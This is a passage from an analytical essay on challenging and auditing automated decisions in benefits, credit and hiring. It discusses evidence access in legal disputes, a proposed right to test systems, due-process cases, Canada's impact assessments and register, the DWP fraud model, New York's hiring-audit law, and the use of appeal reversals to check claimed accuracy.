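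Disagreement on this scale shows that her result depended heavily on luck, but it doesn't show what the result should have been. If she really was a bad risk, the bank happened to use one of the 60 models that classified her correctly. The disagreement therefore seems a better reason to review her case carefully than to approve the loan outright. Agreement doesn't prove much either, because models trained on the same biased records can all make the same mistake.

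Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling supports their argument about access to personal data, but the court did not require companies to train extra models.

### What 168 disputes suggest about evidence

Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025 and recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Challengers had full access if they obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases, and partial access if they obtained only outputs or visible patterns in them. Stewart counted a judgment, a court order, an official finding or a settlement of at least US$50,000 as a win for the challenger.

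| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Ongoing | Share of finished cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Altogether, challengers with some access to evidence won 101 of 109 finished cases (93%), and those without won 1 of 11. Detailed explanations made no visible difference. Among challengers with evidence, the success rate was 92% to 94% whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail, partly or not at all. The four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

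Challengers with full access won less often than those with partial access because six of their lawsuits were against online platforms. Those six failed mainly because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability for what users post. Challengers with full access won all 45 of their other finished cases. (Stewart's text gives 97%, which does not match the table.) The only successful challenge without access was to mass lockouts from California's unemployment benefits, which officials reversed after a public outcry.

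The gap between the 93% and 9% success rates does not measure how much access to evidence would improve the next person's chances. Stewart concedes that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, that people may drop a case when the evidence goes against them, and that strong cases may be more likely both to get evidence and to win. The sample also includes regulators' actions that ended in a formal finding or a settlement above US$50,000, which Stewart counts as wins. Regulators can usually get evidence, so including these actions raises the success rate for cases with access.

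The labels are uncertain too. Stewart coded every case alone. When Stewart rechecked 50 of them two weeks later, 47 got the same access label, which shows consistency, but a second person might have judged the cases differently. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims and no access if their claims stayed general. This rule may have put stronger cases in the partial group. Three of the cases without access were disputes with Uber or Lyft that failed because of arbitration clauses, so evidence would not have helped the challengers.

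The group without access is also tiny, and its size varies within the paper. The summary table has 11 finished cases without access, the table on explanations has 13, and a count of the full case list gives 14, still with only one win. The same list gives 94 wins in 101 finished cases with access. These differences barely affect the gap in success rates. Even if every ongoing case with access failed and every one without it succeeded, the rate would still be higher with access, at 72% compared with 64%.

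The study provides good support for the modest claim that people who sue without evidence rarely win. One of its examples is *State v. Loomis*, the challenge to a secret COMPAS score. If everyone received evidence, many would presumably discover that the decision about them was right.

### A right to test the system

Stewart's remedy is a right to put changed inputs into the system and see what happens. It would work like this:

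1. **Request.** After a harmful decision in which software played a material part, the person has 30 days to ask for access.
2. **Test copy.** The organisation provides the version of the system that made the decision, without revealing its inner workings.
3. **Queries.** The person can change the inputs up to 50 times and see the new scores. A standard set of tests takes 10 to 15 queries.
4. **Appeal.** If a change that should be irrelevant makes a large enough difference, the organisation has to justify it.

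In Stewart's example, Maria, who is 58, applies for an engineering job and scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. If she enters 2011 instead of 1991 as the year she graduated, she gets 0.71, and if she keeps the true year but lists newer technologies on her CV in place of the older ones, she gets 0.69. The employer might defend the second result if the job involves the newer technologies, but it would struggle to defend the first. These tests do not settle the appeal, because someone still has to judge which changes should be irrelevant.

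These tests might also produce too many appeals. Stewart would allow an appeal if a change moved the person's ranking by more than 15 percentile points, and estimates that about 8% of changes would exceed a 20-point limit and 40% a 10-point limit. Even at 8%, someone who ran 15 independent tests would have about a 71% chance of at least one qualifying result (1 − 0.92^15). In practice the tests would overlap, which lowers that figure, and some results would reveal real faults. But if most people who run the tests can appeal, the tests do little to separate bad decisions from good ones.

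A more familiar objection is that people could use test queries to game the system. Stewart argues that 50 queries would reveal less than 1% of how a typical system responds. That eases the worry about someone copying the model, but a cheat may need only one cut-off. By halving the range each time, a person can find a cut-off among 1,000 possible incomes in about ten queries, so 50 queries could locate five. For fraud detection, Stewart would delay the results and let only licensed representatives run the tests, so the woman who lost her housing benefit over a fraud score would need one of these representatives. Organisations could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced tests too.

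Stewart expects the testing system to cost less than a tenth as much as deploying the software. The estimate is based partly on American credit disputes, which number about 8 million a year and cost US$5 to US$10 each. But checking an entry in a credit file is simpler than keeping old models running and defending their results. The case workers whom Huang and Grote recommend would add to the cost. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an organisation that cannot afford to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. It would be cheaper for the organisation to run the standard tests itself when someone asks and send a short report in plain language, as Stewart proposes for the most serious decisions.

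### Hearings and home care in the United States

A person with evidence against a decision needs a hearing at which to present it. In the United States, constitutional due process determines what kind of hearing a government agency must offer. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned people in New York who had lost their welfare payments. The Supreme Court ruled that the authorities had to hold a hearing before stopping payments, because a family with no other income cannot wait for an appeal. Recipients had the right to speak in person, question witnesses and get a decision from someone impartial. The court also said that a hearing must suit the "capacities and circumstances" of the people being heard.

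In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. It reasoned that recipients were not necessarily poor and that medical records would answer most questions. Landau and colleagues list three things courts have weighed since: what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much an extra safeguard would help, and the burden on the government.

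Suppose an agency uses software to stop 1,000 payments a year, and holding a hearing before each stop would cost $300, or $300,000 in total. If 200 of the stops are mistakes and hearings catch half of them, each mistake prevented costs $3,000, a small sum if it keeps a family in its home. If only ten are mistakes and hearings still catch half, each one prevented costs $60,000. The software's error rate can therefore affect whether the constitution requires a hearing, but claimants rarely know that rate.

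An Idaho case shows how much a challenge can depend on access to the formula behind a decision. The state used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. When some budgets fell, the state called the formula a trade secret. The people affected obtained it through a lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and learned that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records because of errors before building the formula. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the tool set budgets arbitrarily and violated due process.

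Nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person received until 2016, when the state switched to an algorithm. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018. According to Lecher, an assessor had recorded one person as having no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The lawsuit also revealed that the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly. But the claimants in the state case, *Ledgerwood*, won because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice before changing the rules, and a judge barred the algorithm in 2018.

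A victory on that ground protects everyone, including people who never complained, but it may not last, because a state can announce the same formula properly and adopt it again. Idaho's claimants won by challenging the quality of the tool itself, which is harder for a state to get around.

### Correcting everyone else's case

The strongest argument against relying on individual appeals is that few people make them and the system doesn't change. Suppose software wrongly stops 10,000 people's benefits. If 4% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 320 cases and leaves 9,680 wrong. Even if 20% appealed, 8,400 would stay wrong. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes find appeals especially hard, because they may have no lawyer and cannot easily take time off work. Each hearing also covers only one decision, so an error that affects everybody can go unnoticed.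 Even if a tribunal finds the error, as Australia's did with Robodebt, the agency may carry on as before.

Individual appeals can still be the fastest help for someone about to lose a home, and a lawyer may discover a general fault through a single client. But when an appeal reveals such a fault, there needs to be some way to correct it for the other people it affected.

People can challenge a decision as a group, as in the Idaho class action. Stewart suggests that people who test a system should be able to share their results, and that a consistent pattern should lead to a class action or a regulator's investigation. Sharing would make the tests more convincing, since the same odd result from 200 applicants is harder to dismiss than a single one. Group cases are slow, though, and arbitration clauses often prevent them.

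The other is automatic correction. When an agency learns that a fault has affected one person, it would have to look for others affected by the same fault and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal. The Dutch government did this for students when it reversed every decision based on DUO's risk profile. Digital records make the search easier. If Aisha's bank missed her final car payment because a lender's file arrived late, it can look up everyone else in that file. If she instead won her appeal by showing that she was about to start a better-paid job, the bank could not do the same, because that fact applies only to her. Reviewers would therefore have to record why each decision was wrong.

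Such a duty could backfire in two ways. An agency might quietly give in to everyone who appeals, to avoid a ruling that would oblige it to reopen thousands of cases. The duty should therefore begin when the agency discovers the fault, whether or not anyone has ruled on it. Rechecking old cases would also find people who had been overpaid, so one claimant's successful appeal could leave others with debts. The law could prevent this by allowing only corrections that benefit the person, except in cases of fraud. Ensuring that the agency had searched properly would be harder, because a tribunal that hears single cases cannot see the ones the agency missed.

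## Checks on the whole system: impact assessments, registers, audits and bans

An appeal begins only after a decision has gone against someone. Other checks examine the whole system, and some of them happen before it has affected anyone. In order of time, they are:

| Check | Who does it | What they can see | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice to use the system | Ministers, councillors or managers | The plan, its cost and the alternatives | They can drop the plan cheaply |
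| Impact assessment | Usually the agency itself | The intended use and expected risks | Extra safeguards, rarely a refusal |
| Public register | The agency writes it, and anyone can read it | Whatever the agency publishes | Nothing automatic |
| Testing | The agency or its supplier | Results on old cases or in a trial | Retraining, a new threshold or cancellation |
| Audit in use | An auditor, regulator or researcher | Real decisions, if the agency gives access | A critical report, sometimes a fine |
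| Suspension | The agency, a regulator or a court | Evidence from the earlier checks | The system stops, and old decisions may need correcting |

Checks made later in a system's life can draw on better evidence, but their findings are harder to act on. A system is easy to cancel before launch, when nobody yet knows how it will treat real people. After five years there are plenty of decisions to examine, but the agency may be counting on the savings and may have lost the staff who did the work by hand. The difficulty of withdrawing a system is a good reason for Green's proposal that agencies prove the case for one before adopting it. Most existing rules apply only after an agency has chosen its system.

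### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has required impact assessments for federal systems since 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete a questionnaire about a planned system and publish the results before using it. The department must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns points to the answers and converts the percentage score into one of four levels, which determine the safeguards.

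| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who may decide | Outside review | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–25% | Little or none | Software alone | None | None |
| 2 | 26–50% | Moderate | Software alone | At least one expert | None |
| 3 | 51–75% | High | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| 4 | 76–100% | Very high | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Treasury Board |

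According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also applies when software only assists an officer. A department therefore cannot avoid an assessment by having a clerk approve the results, which is an advantage over laws that cover only fully automated decisions.

The main weakness is that the department assesses itself. One of the published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine learning tool that looks for employment insurance claims where a recalculation would change nothing. The tool scored 30 points, which put it at level 1, so the department needs no outside review, does not have to notify claimants and may let the software decide alone. That seems reasonable if the tool is nearly always right, but a claimant could miss out on money without knowing it if the tool wrongly skips a recalculation,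 and no outside expert has to check how often this happens.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers from level 2 upwards can come from a university, a charity, another federal body or a private vendor. Some will be more independent than others.

### What registers leave out

In November 2025 Canada published its first federal AI register, covering 409 systems at 42 of its more than 200 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, reviewed every entry. About 86% of the systems are for government employees. Many entries describe the technology and the time it should save, but few explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise the system's mistakes. Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses.

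The border agency uses a tool called SSAName3 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry gives almost no detail about how officers review its matches. A traveller could not learn from the entry whether an officer is free to ignore the tool.

Chinook, which the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, does not appear in the register under that name. The department says Chinook is not AI. That may be correct, but a register limited to AI would also have left out Robodebt, which only averaged people's incomes.

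Das and colleagues also cite a finding that only 4% of 303 automated tools in Canada had a publicly available government assessment. The directive may not have applied to all of them, so the other 96% did not necessarily break the rules. Das and colleagues studied the register's entries rather than the agencies, so they cannot tell whether staff get good training that is unrecorded there.

The United Kingdom introduced its register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in 2021. Few bodies used it until the government made it compulsory for departments, by policy rather than by law. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 125 records in April 2026, all but nine published since the start of 2025.

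One of the newer records covers a fraud model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits. DWP withheld information in 17 fields, including how much data the model uses and who has access to it, because it believes the details would help fraudsters. Someone who requests the same information under freedom of information law can complain to a regulator if DWP refuses, but the register has no such procedure. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework" when they decide what to leave out.

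### How DWP tested its fraud model

People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021 a model has scored these requests for fraud risk and sent the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports a test of the model on requests from April 2024 to March 2025.

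The employee also receives some randomly chosen requests and does not know which requests the model picked or what score it gave them, which should reduce automation bias. The random sample also shows how common fraud is among people the model did not flag, which Amsterdam could not find out from its past investigations. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding high-risk requests.

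To test for unfairness, DWP compared how often the model referred each group and how often an employee then declined the request. It treated a difference as notable if one group's rate was less than 0.80 or more than 1.25 times the comparison group's. The model referred claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were more likely to be right. It also referred some older groups more often, but those referrals were less likely to be right. It referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although employees declined the two groups' referred requests at about the same rate.

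DWP considers it a good sign when a group with more referrals also has a larger share of correct referrals. But, as in Amsterdam, this is a poor measure of the burden on honest people. If the model referred 4% of requests from one group and 2% from another, and 30% of the referrals were correct in both, people in the first group would be twice as likely to face a needless check. DWP also counts a referral as correct if the employee declined the request, so an employee's prejudice could make the model look accurate.

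Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP tested. DWP asks claimants about others, such as ethnicity, but fewer than 70% of those the model flagged gave a usable answer, and DWP does not analyse such data below that level. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. A voluntary survey of referred claimants, or a separate study with better data, might provide some of the missing evidence.

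DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept using the model while planning to retrain it. An earlier internal analysis had also found disparities, by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but no "immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. There was no rule set in advance for how large a disparity DWP could accept.

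One referral usually does modest harm. Requests that an employee approves after a referral take a median of one day longer than those approved automatically, though a day can matter to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food. The benefits are also modest. DWP told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then declined, or roughly 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. Other controls prevented much more fraud. DWP's assessment had compared the model with doing nothing and with demanding full evidence from everyone, but comparing it with spending the same money on those other controls would have been more useful. DWP has not disclosed what the model cost.

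The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, has since examined whether the model discriminated by nationality. It visited DWP, saw classified information and decided in August 2026 to take no further action, as it reports in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It was reassured partly because the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. This is weak evidence, because Amsterdam's first model did not use nationality either and still flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The authority may have seen stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot judge it.

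### A new test on benefit reviews

In November 2026 DWP was testing another model on live claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the model helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review, while staff make all the decisions. Researchers have warned that it could disadvantage some claimants. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people are getting the right amount, and can reveal underpayments as well as overpayments or fraud.

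A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked in Parliament how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the figures. The answer may be literally true, because an employee looks at each request that the advances model flags, but it left the MP unable to judge how the models affect people.

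A live test can be a good way to find out whether a model works. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, below the 24% that DWP had expected, so 800 of every 1,000 reviews involved people whose claims were correct. Raising the share of incorrect claims to 30% with the new model would be a large improvement, but 700 of every 1,000 reviews would still involve people with correct claims. DWP should therefore measure the time and worry that reviews cause claimants as well as the number of errors they find. It could also include randomly chosen claims, as it does with advances, and announce in advance which results would make it stop.

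### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about a tool at least ten business days before using it. The city can fine them up to US$500 for a first violation and up to US$1,500 for later ones.

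The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the group with the highest one. The result is the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
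|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 54 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 27 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination. In this example, the ratio is 0.85 for all women compared with all men and 0.82 for all Black applicants compared with all white applicants, so both look acceptable. The problem appears only when the auditor combines sex and race, as the city requires.

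A low ratio does not break Local Law 144, because the law sets no minimum. The employer only has to publish the result, although an applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested the age discrimination claim that Derek Mobley is bringing against Workday. It also does not show whether the tool picks good employees.

The ratio also cannot identify which applicants the tool treated unfairly. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes changing the facts in an application that reveal race, sex or age, scoring it again, and having a person review the case if the decision changes. On census data about income, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes found 55% of the people who had lost out, while choosing cases by group membership found 6%. Barach also used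 the rescoring to define who had lost out, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The method could still help an employer with a poor ratio decide which rejections to reopen.

For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices about the tools. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if the tool replaces human judgement or counts for more than anything else in the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply, and an outsider cannot check.

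New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied on complaints to find violations but had received only two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool that the employer never mentioned. Those who do try to complain may also be misdirected: when the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place.

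### Using appeals to test a claimed accuracy

An agency's appeal records can sometimes disprove its claims about accuracy without a new audit. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, develop the method for posts that online platforms remove. They work at Meta, which runs such platforms, and the paper is purely theoretical, but the same arithmetic applies to refused benefits.

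Precision is the share of adverse decisions that are right. Suppose an agency makes one million adverse decisions and claims 99% precision, which allows for about 10,000 wrong decisions. If the agency later reverses 15,000 decisions on appeal and those reversals are correct, at least 15,000 decisions were wrong and the claim is false. This holds even if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, because any errors among the decisions nobody appealed would only add to the 15,000.

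The main limit is that the second review can be wrong too. The claim is disproved only if

R × (1 − e) > D × (1 − P)

Here D is the number of adverse decisions, P is the claimed precision, R is the number of reversals, and e is the share of reversals that do not show an error in the original decision. In the example, the claim fails if 15,000 × (1 − e) exceeds 10,000, which happens when e is less than one third. The agency can publish that threshold and let readers judge whether an e that high is plausible.

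New evidence causes a similar problem. KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage imply that insurers at least partly reversed about 306,000 of their 3.2 million refusals in 2023, or 9.6%. An insurer with the same reversal rate that claimed 95% precision would seem to be wrong. But the claim could still be true if about 48% of the reversals happened because a doctor sent in missing paperwork, which is quite possible. An agency using this test should therefore record why it reversed each decision.

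Reversals must also be counted against the set of decisions that the appeals came from. Appeals decided this year may concern last year's refusals, and counting them against this year's total could make the system look worse than it is. An appeal body that gives people the benefit of the doubt applies a different standard from the original decision-maker, so its reversals do not prove that the first decisions broke the original standard.

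The test can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. If only 0.2% of people appeal, as the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege, a million refusals can lead to at most 2,000 reversals, too few to disprove even a claim of 99% precision. An agency could also pass by rejecting more appeals. And if it defines accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, the test is circular, because the claim and the evidence are the same number. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the EU's rules for online platforms do not define "accuracy" or require platforms to set a target in advance. The test also does not measure discrimination.

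Comparing reversals with an auditor's highest plausible estimate of the number of errors is less useful, because reversals should almost never exceed a sound estimate, however bad the system is. When reversals do exceed the estimate, the most likely explanation is a fault in the audit or in the matching of records.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will make several of these checks compulsory. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, test its accuracy, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. For most high-risk uses, including benefit decisions, the supplier may certify its own compliance. A public body must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, send the results to a regulator and register the use. Regulators can have a system corrected or withdrawn,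 and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A supplier can avoid most of these duties if the system does only a minor preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 delayed them until December 2027. The delay gives regulators and companies time to agree on technical standards, but people affected by existing systems must wait another 16 months for these protections. The Act's bans on some kinds of social scoring and on predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits are already in force. An ordinary benefit-fraud score based on a person's claim records probably falls outside both bans.

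In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and offer a way to appeal. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment, though that person can belong to the same agency. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

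The rule about stopping is stronger than anything that applied to DWP. But an agency may argue that a score is not a principal basis for its decisions, much as Houston argued that its teacher scores were only one factor. The memorandum replaced a 2024 version that had also told agencies to look for and reduce discrimination by algorithms. The current memorandum does not bind state agencies, such as the one behind Michigan's false fraud findings.

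Australia's Attorney-General's Department consulted in late 2024 on a legal framework for automated decisions by the federal government, including safeguards before launch, during use and after a decision. The framework was still a plan in 2026. A private member's bill offered another route, though such bills rarely pass without government support. Whichever version succeeds should cover systems that apply simple rules as well as AI, as Canada's directive does, because a law limited to AI would not have applied to Robodebt, the scheme that prompted the reform.

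### Better audits or a halt

Supporters of audits can point to New York City, where the city's department and the state comptroller looked at the same 32 companies and the comptroller's independent staff found at least 17 times as many possible violations as the department did. But independence was not enough, because the comptroller could only recommend improvements. An audit is more likely to lead to change if a bad result has a consequence that the agency cannot waive, such as having to switch the system off until it passes.

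Critics expect audits and registers to turn into paperwork. Das and colleagues warn of a "performative compliance exercise", in which an agency discloses a great deal that nobody can use to challenge it. Plenty of evidence supports this view, including the missing Canadian assessments and the 18 audits in New York. Yet even weak disclosure can help people outside the agency. Outsiders know that DWP's model refers foreign nationals more often only because DWP published its test, and MPs, charities and journalists have used the test to press for more disclosure. DWP published it only after campaigners had been asking for some time, which suggests that publication should not depend on the agency's goodwill.

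The third position is that some uses should stop. In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism urged a halt to data-driven profiling until safeguards exist. The childcare benefits scandal and the student-grant checks support this call, because in both cases the authorities used a discriminatory system for years before anyone corrected it. A halt shifts the burden of delay from the people who would have been profiled to the agency, which loses the savings from profiling while it develops its tests.

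The main objection is that agencies would still have to choose whom to check. Caseworkers can be biased, as Amsterdam's were, and random checks affect more honest people. Suppose 30% of the requests a model flags are fraudulent, compared with 10% of those picked at random, in line with DWP's claim that its model is three times as effective. To find 300 fraudulent requests, DWP would have to check 1,000 people with the model, 700 of them honest, or 3,000 people at random, 2,700 of them honest. Random selection spreads the burden evenly but places it on nearly four times as many honest people.

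The case for a halt therefore depends on the system, and is strongest where the agency cannot test for discrimination and would lose little by stopping. DWP's advances model comes close, since DWP has tested only one protected characteristic and the direct savings are small. A halt would also need clear conditions for ending it, and someone outside the agency to decide when the agency had met them. Otherwise, a halt "until safeguards exist" could last indefinitely, or end once the agency had merely completed more paperwork.

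A ban on all profiling would go too far if it stopped scores that lead only to an offer of help, such as those Georgia State University used to advise students. An error in one of those scores might waste a few hours of an adviser's time, but that does less harm than a wrong fraud score, which can stop someone's income.
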